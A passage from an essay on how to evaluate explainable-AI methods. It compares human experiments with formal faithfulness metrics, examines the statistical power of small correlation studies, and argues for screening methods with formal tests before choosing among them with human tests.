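In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) asked 62 people whether faces were happy or angry while showing only the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest. The choice of method made the most difference when about 15% of the pixels were visible. Above 45%, people recognised the expressions reliably with every method, so the task could no longer distinguish between them.

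To help people, an explanation must also be relevant to the decision they have to make. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with saliency maps, mentions the criticism that these maps do not let people verify a prediction. A map may correctly show that a network based its prediction on the dog in an image, but someone who cannot tell a husky from a malamute still won't know whether the label "husky" is right.

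Buçinca and colleagues tested how well results from an artificial task apply to a real decision. In a second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Some had no help, some saw only the AI's recommendation, and the rest saw the recommendation with both kinds of explanation in turn.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
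| Predicting the AI: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Own decision: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Own decision: preferred by | 37% | 63% |

People preferred the similar meals in the prediction task, but in the real task they preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients more, even though the similar meals made them better at catching the AI's errors. That advantage did not appear in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's decision forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decision can ignore it.

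They repeated both experiments and got the same main results. When they asked 11 more people to make the real decision while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. This fits their suggestion, since talking about an explanation also makes people attend to it, but 11 people is a very small sample.

The case against artificial tasks is weaker for accuracy than for preference. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation in either task, so the prediction task gave the same result as the other task on that measure. Explanations also improved accuracy only modestly. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with explanations added. If the AI was right 75% of the time, as it was in the first experiment, people who accepted every recommendation would have done just as well.

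### What a missing correlation proves

These failures have led some researchers to claim that formal metrics don't indicate how useful an explanation is. Colin and colleagues found no clear relation between three faithfulness metrics and how much a method helped people. They suggest that such metrics may no longer help the field advance, and that focusing on faithfulness seems to make explanations less useful.

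They compared six methods. The usual test of a correlation r between n pairs of scores computes

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With n = 6, the result reaches the 5% level only if t is beyond 2.776 in either direction. Solving for r gives

r = 2.776 / √(2.776² + 4) = 0.81

In a study of six methods, any correlation smaller than 0.81 counts as "not significant". If the true correlation were 0.5, which would make a metric quite useful, such a study would detect it only about one time in six. An observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.81 and 0.81. The suggestion that faithfulness harms usefulness also comes from six methods, so it has the same weakness.

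Noise makes the problem worse. Random error in the two measures shrinks a correlation to roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the human score)

where reliability is the share of the variation in a score that isn't noise. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4. In the leaf task, each method's usefulness score comes from about 30 people who made 21 predictions each. Even if all those predictions were independent, chance would give each score a standard error of about 0.02. The standard deviation of the six scores is only 0.03, so nearly half of their variance could be noise.

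All six methods were also well established. A metric that can separate good methods from bad ones may still be unable to rank the good ones. For example, a correlation of 0.8 across a wide range of methods would fall to about 0.55 among methods with half the spread in metric scores.

The null result does count against the idea that a metric could replace experiments with people. If both measures had little noise, a true correlation of 0.95 would reach significance about nine times in ten, even with six methods. So Colin and colleagues have fairly good evidence that none of their metrics is a near-perfect substitute for human experiments, but little evidence that the metrics are useless.

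Biessmann and Refiano state in their title that metrics with and without people "are not correlated", but they compared only three methods and reported rankings instead of a correlation. With three methods, a correlation would have to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant. People recognised expressions on partly hidden faces best with guided backpropagation, then layer-wise relevance propagation, then the gradient. When the network classified the same faces, no method was clearly best.

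The human test also measured how recognisable a method's pixels left the face, rather than how well people understood the network, because participants were asked to name the facial expression. Guided backpropagation's maps resemble an edge detector's, and a face drawn in edges is easy to read whether or not the network uses those edges.

Later work has not settled the question. Kares and colleagues again compared three methods and found that guided backpropagation had the best metric scores, but Grad-CAM helped people most in judging the classifier. Some metrics were associated with how well people estimated the network's accuracy on different classes of image, though often in a counterintuitive direction. Kazmierczak and colleagues covered 20 methods, but they collected ratings and did not measure whether the explanations helped people.

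A better study would compare 29 methods, enough for a true correlation of 0.5 to reach statistical significance about four times in five. This is affordable: at the $50 per method and task that Colin and colleagues paid, it would cost about $1,450 for one task, although noise would increase the number of methods or participants needed.

### Formal tests, human tests or both

Formal tests alone are most appropriate when the purpose of an explanation is accuracy itself. For example, a US lender has to state the factors it actually used to refuse credit, whether or not the applicant makes good use of them. Human results can also fail to reveal that an explanation is false, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation. Researchers can run formal tests on thousands of inputs, including rare ones that an experiment with people would leave out. But someone who relies on formal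 tests alone for any other purpose has to assume that the last three premises hold.

The case for relying on human tests alone is that they directly measure whether an explanation helps people. If people who see an explanation catch more of a model's errors, it matters little which metric ranked it first. But the result is specific to one task and one group of people, as the meals experiment shows. People's ratings of explanations are even riskier to rely on. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading explanations made people almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model as truthful explanations that revealed its bias did. A performance test could miss the same danger if its examples left out the cases where the bias matters.

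It is better to use formal tests to exclude methods and human tests to choose among the rest. A formal test can show that a method returns the same map for networks that respond to different things, which users could not discover from the map. Formal metrics are bad at ranking good methods, but this use doesn't require them to. With fewer methods left to compare, the human experiment can test each one with more people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as complementary, and no single metric as enough for every task.

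Screening methods with formal tests before a human experiment only works if a method is excluded for a demonstrated fault and not just a low rank. If Kares and colleagues had kept only the method with the best metric scores, they would have dropped Grad-CAM, which helped people most. Researchers can check the cutoff by including a few excluded methods in the human experiment. If those methods help people on cases chosen to expose their supposed faults, the formal test is probably excluding the wrong methods.
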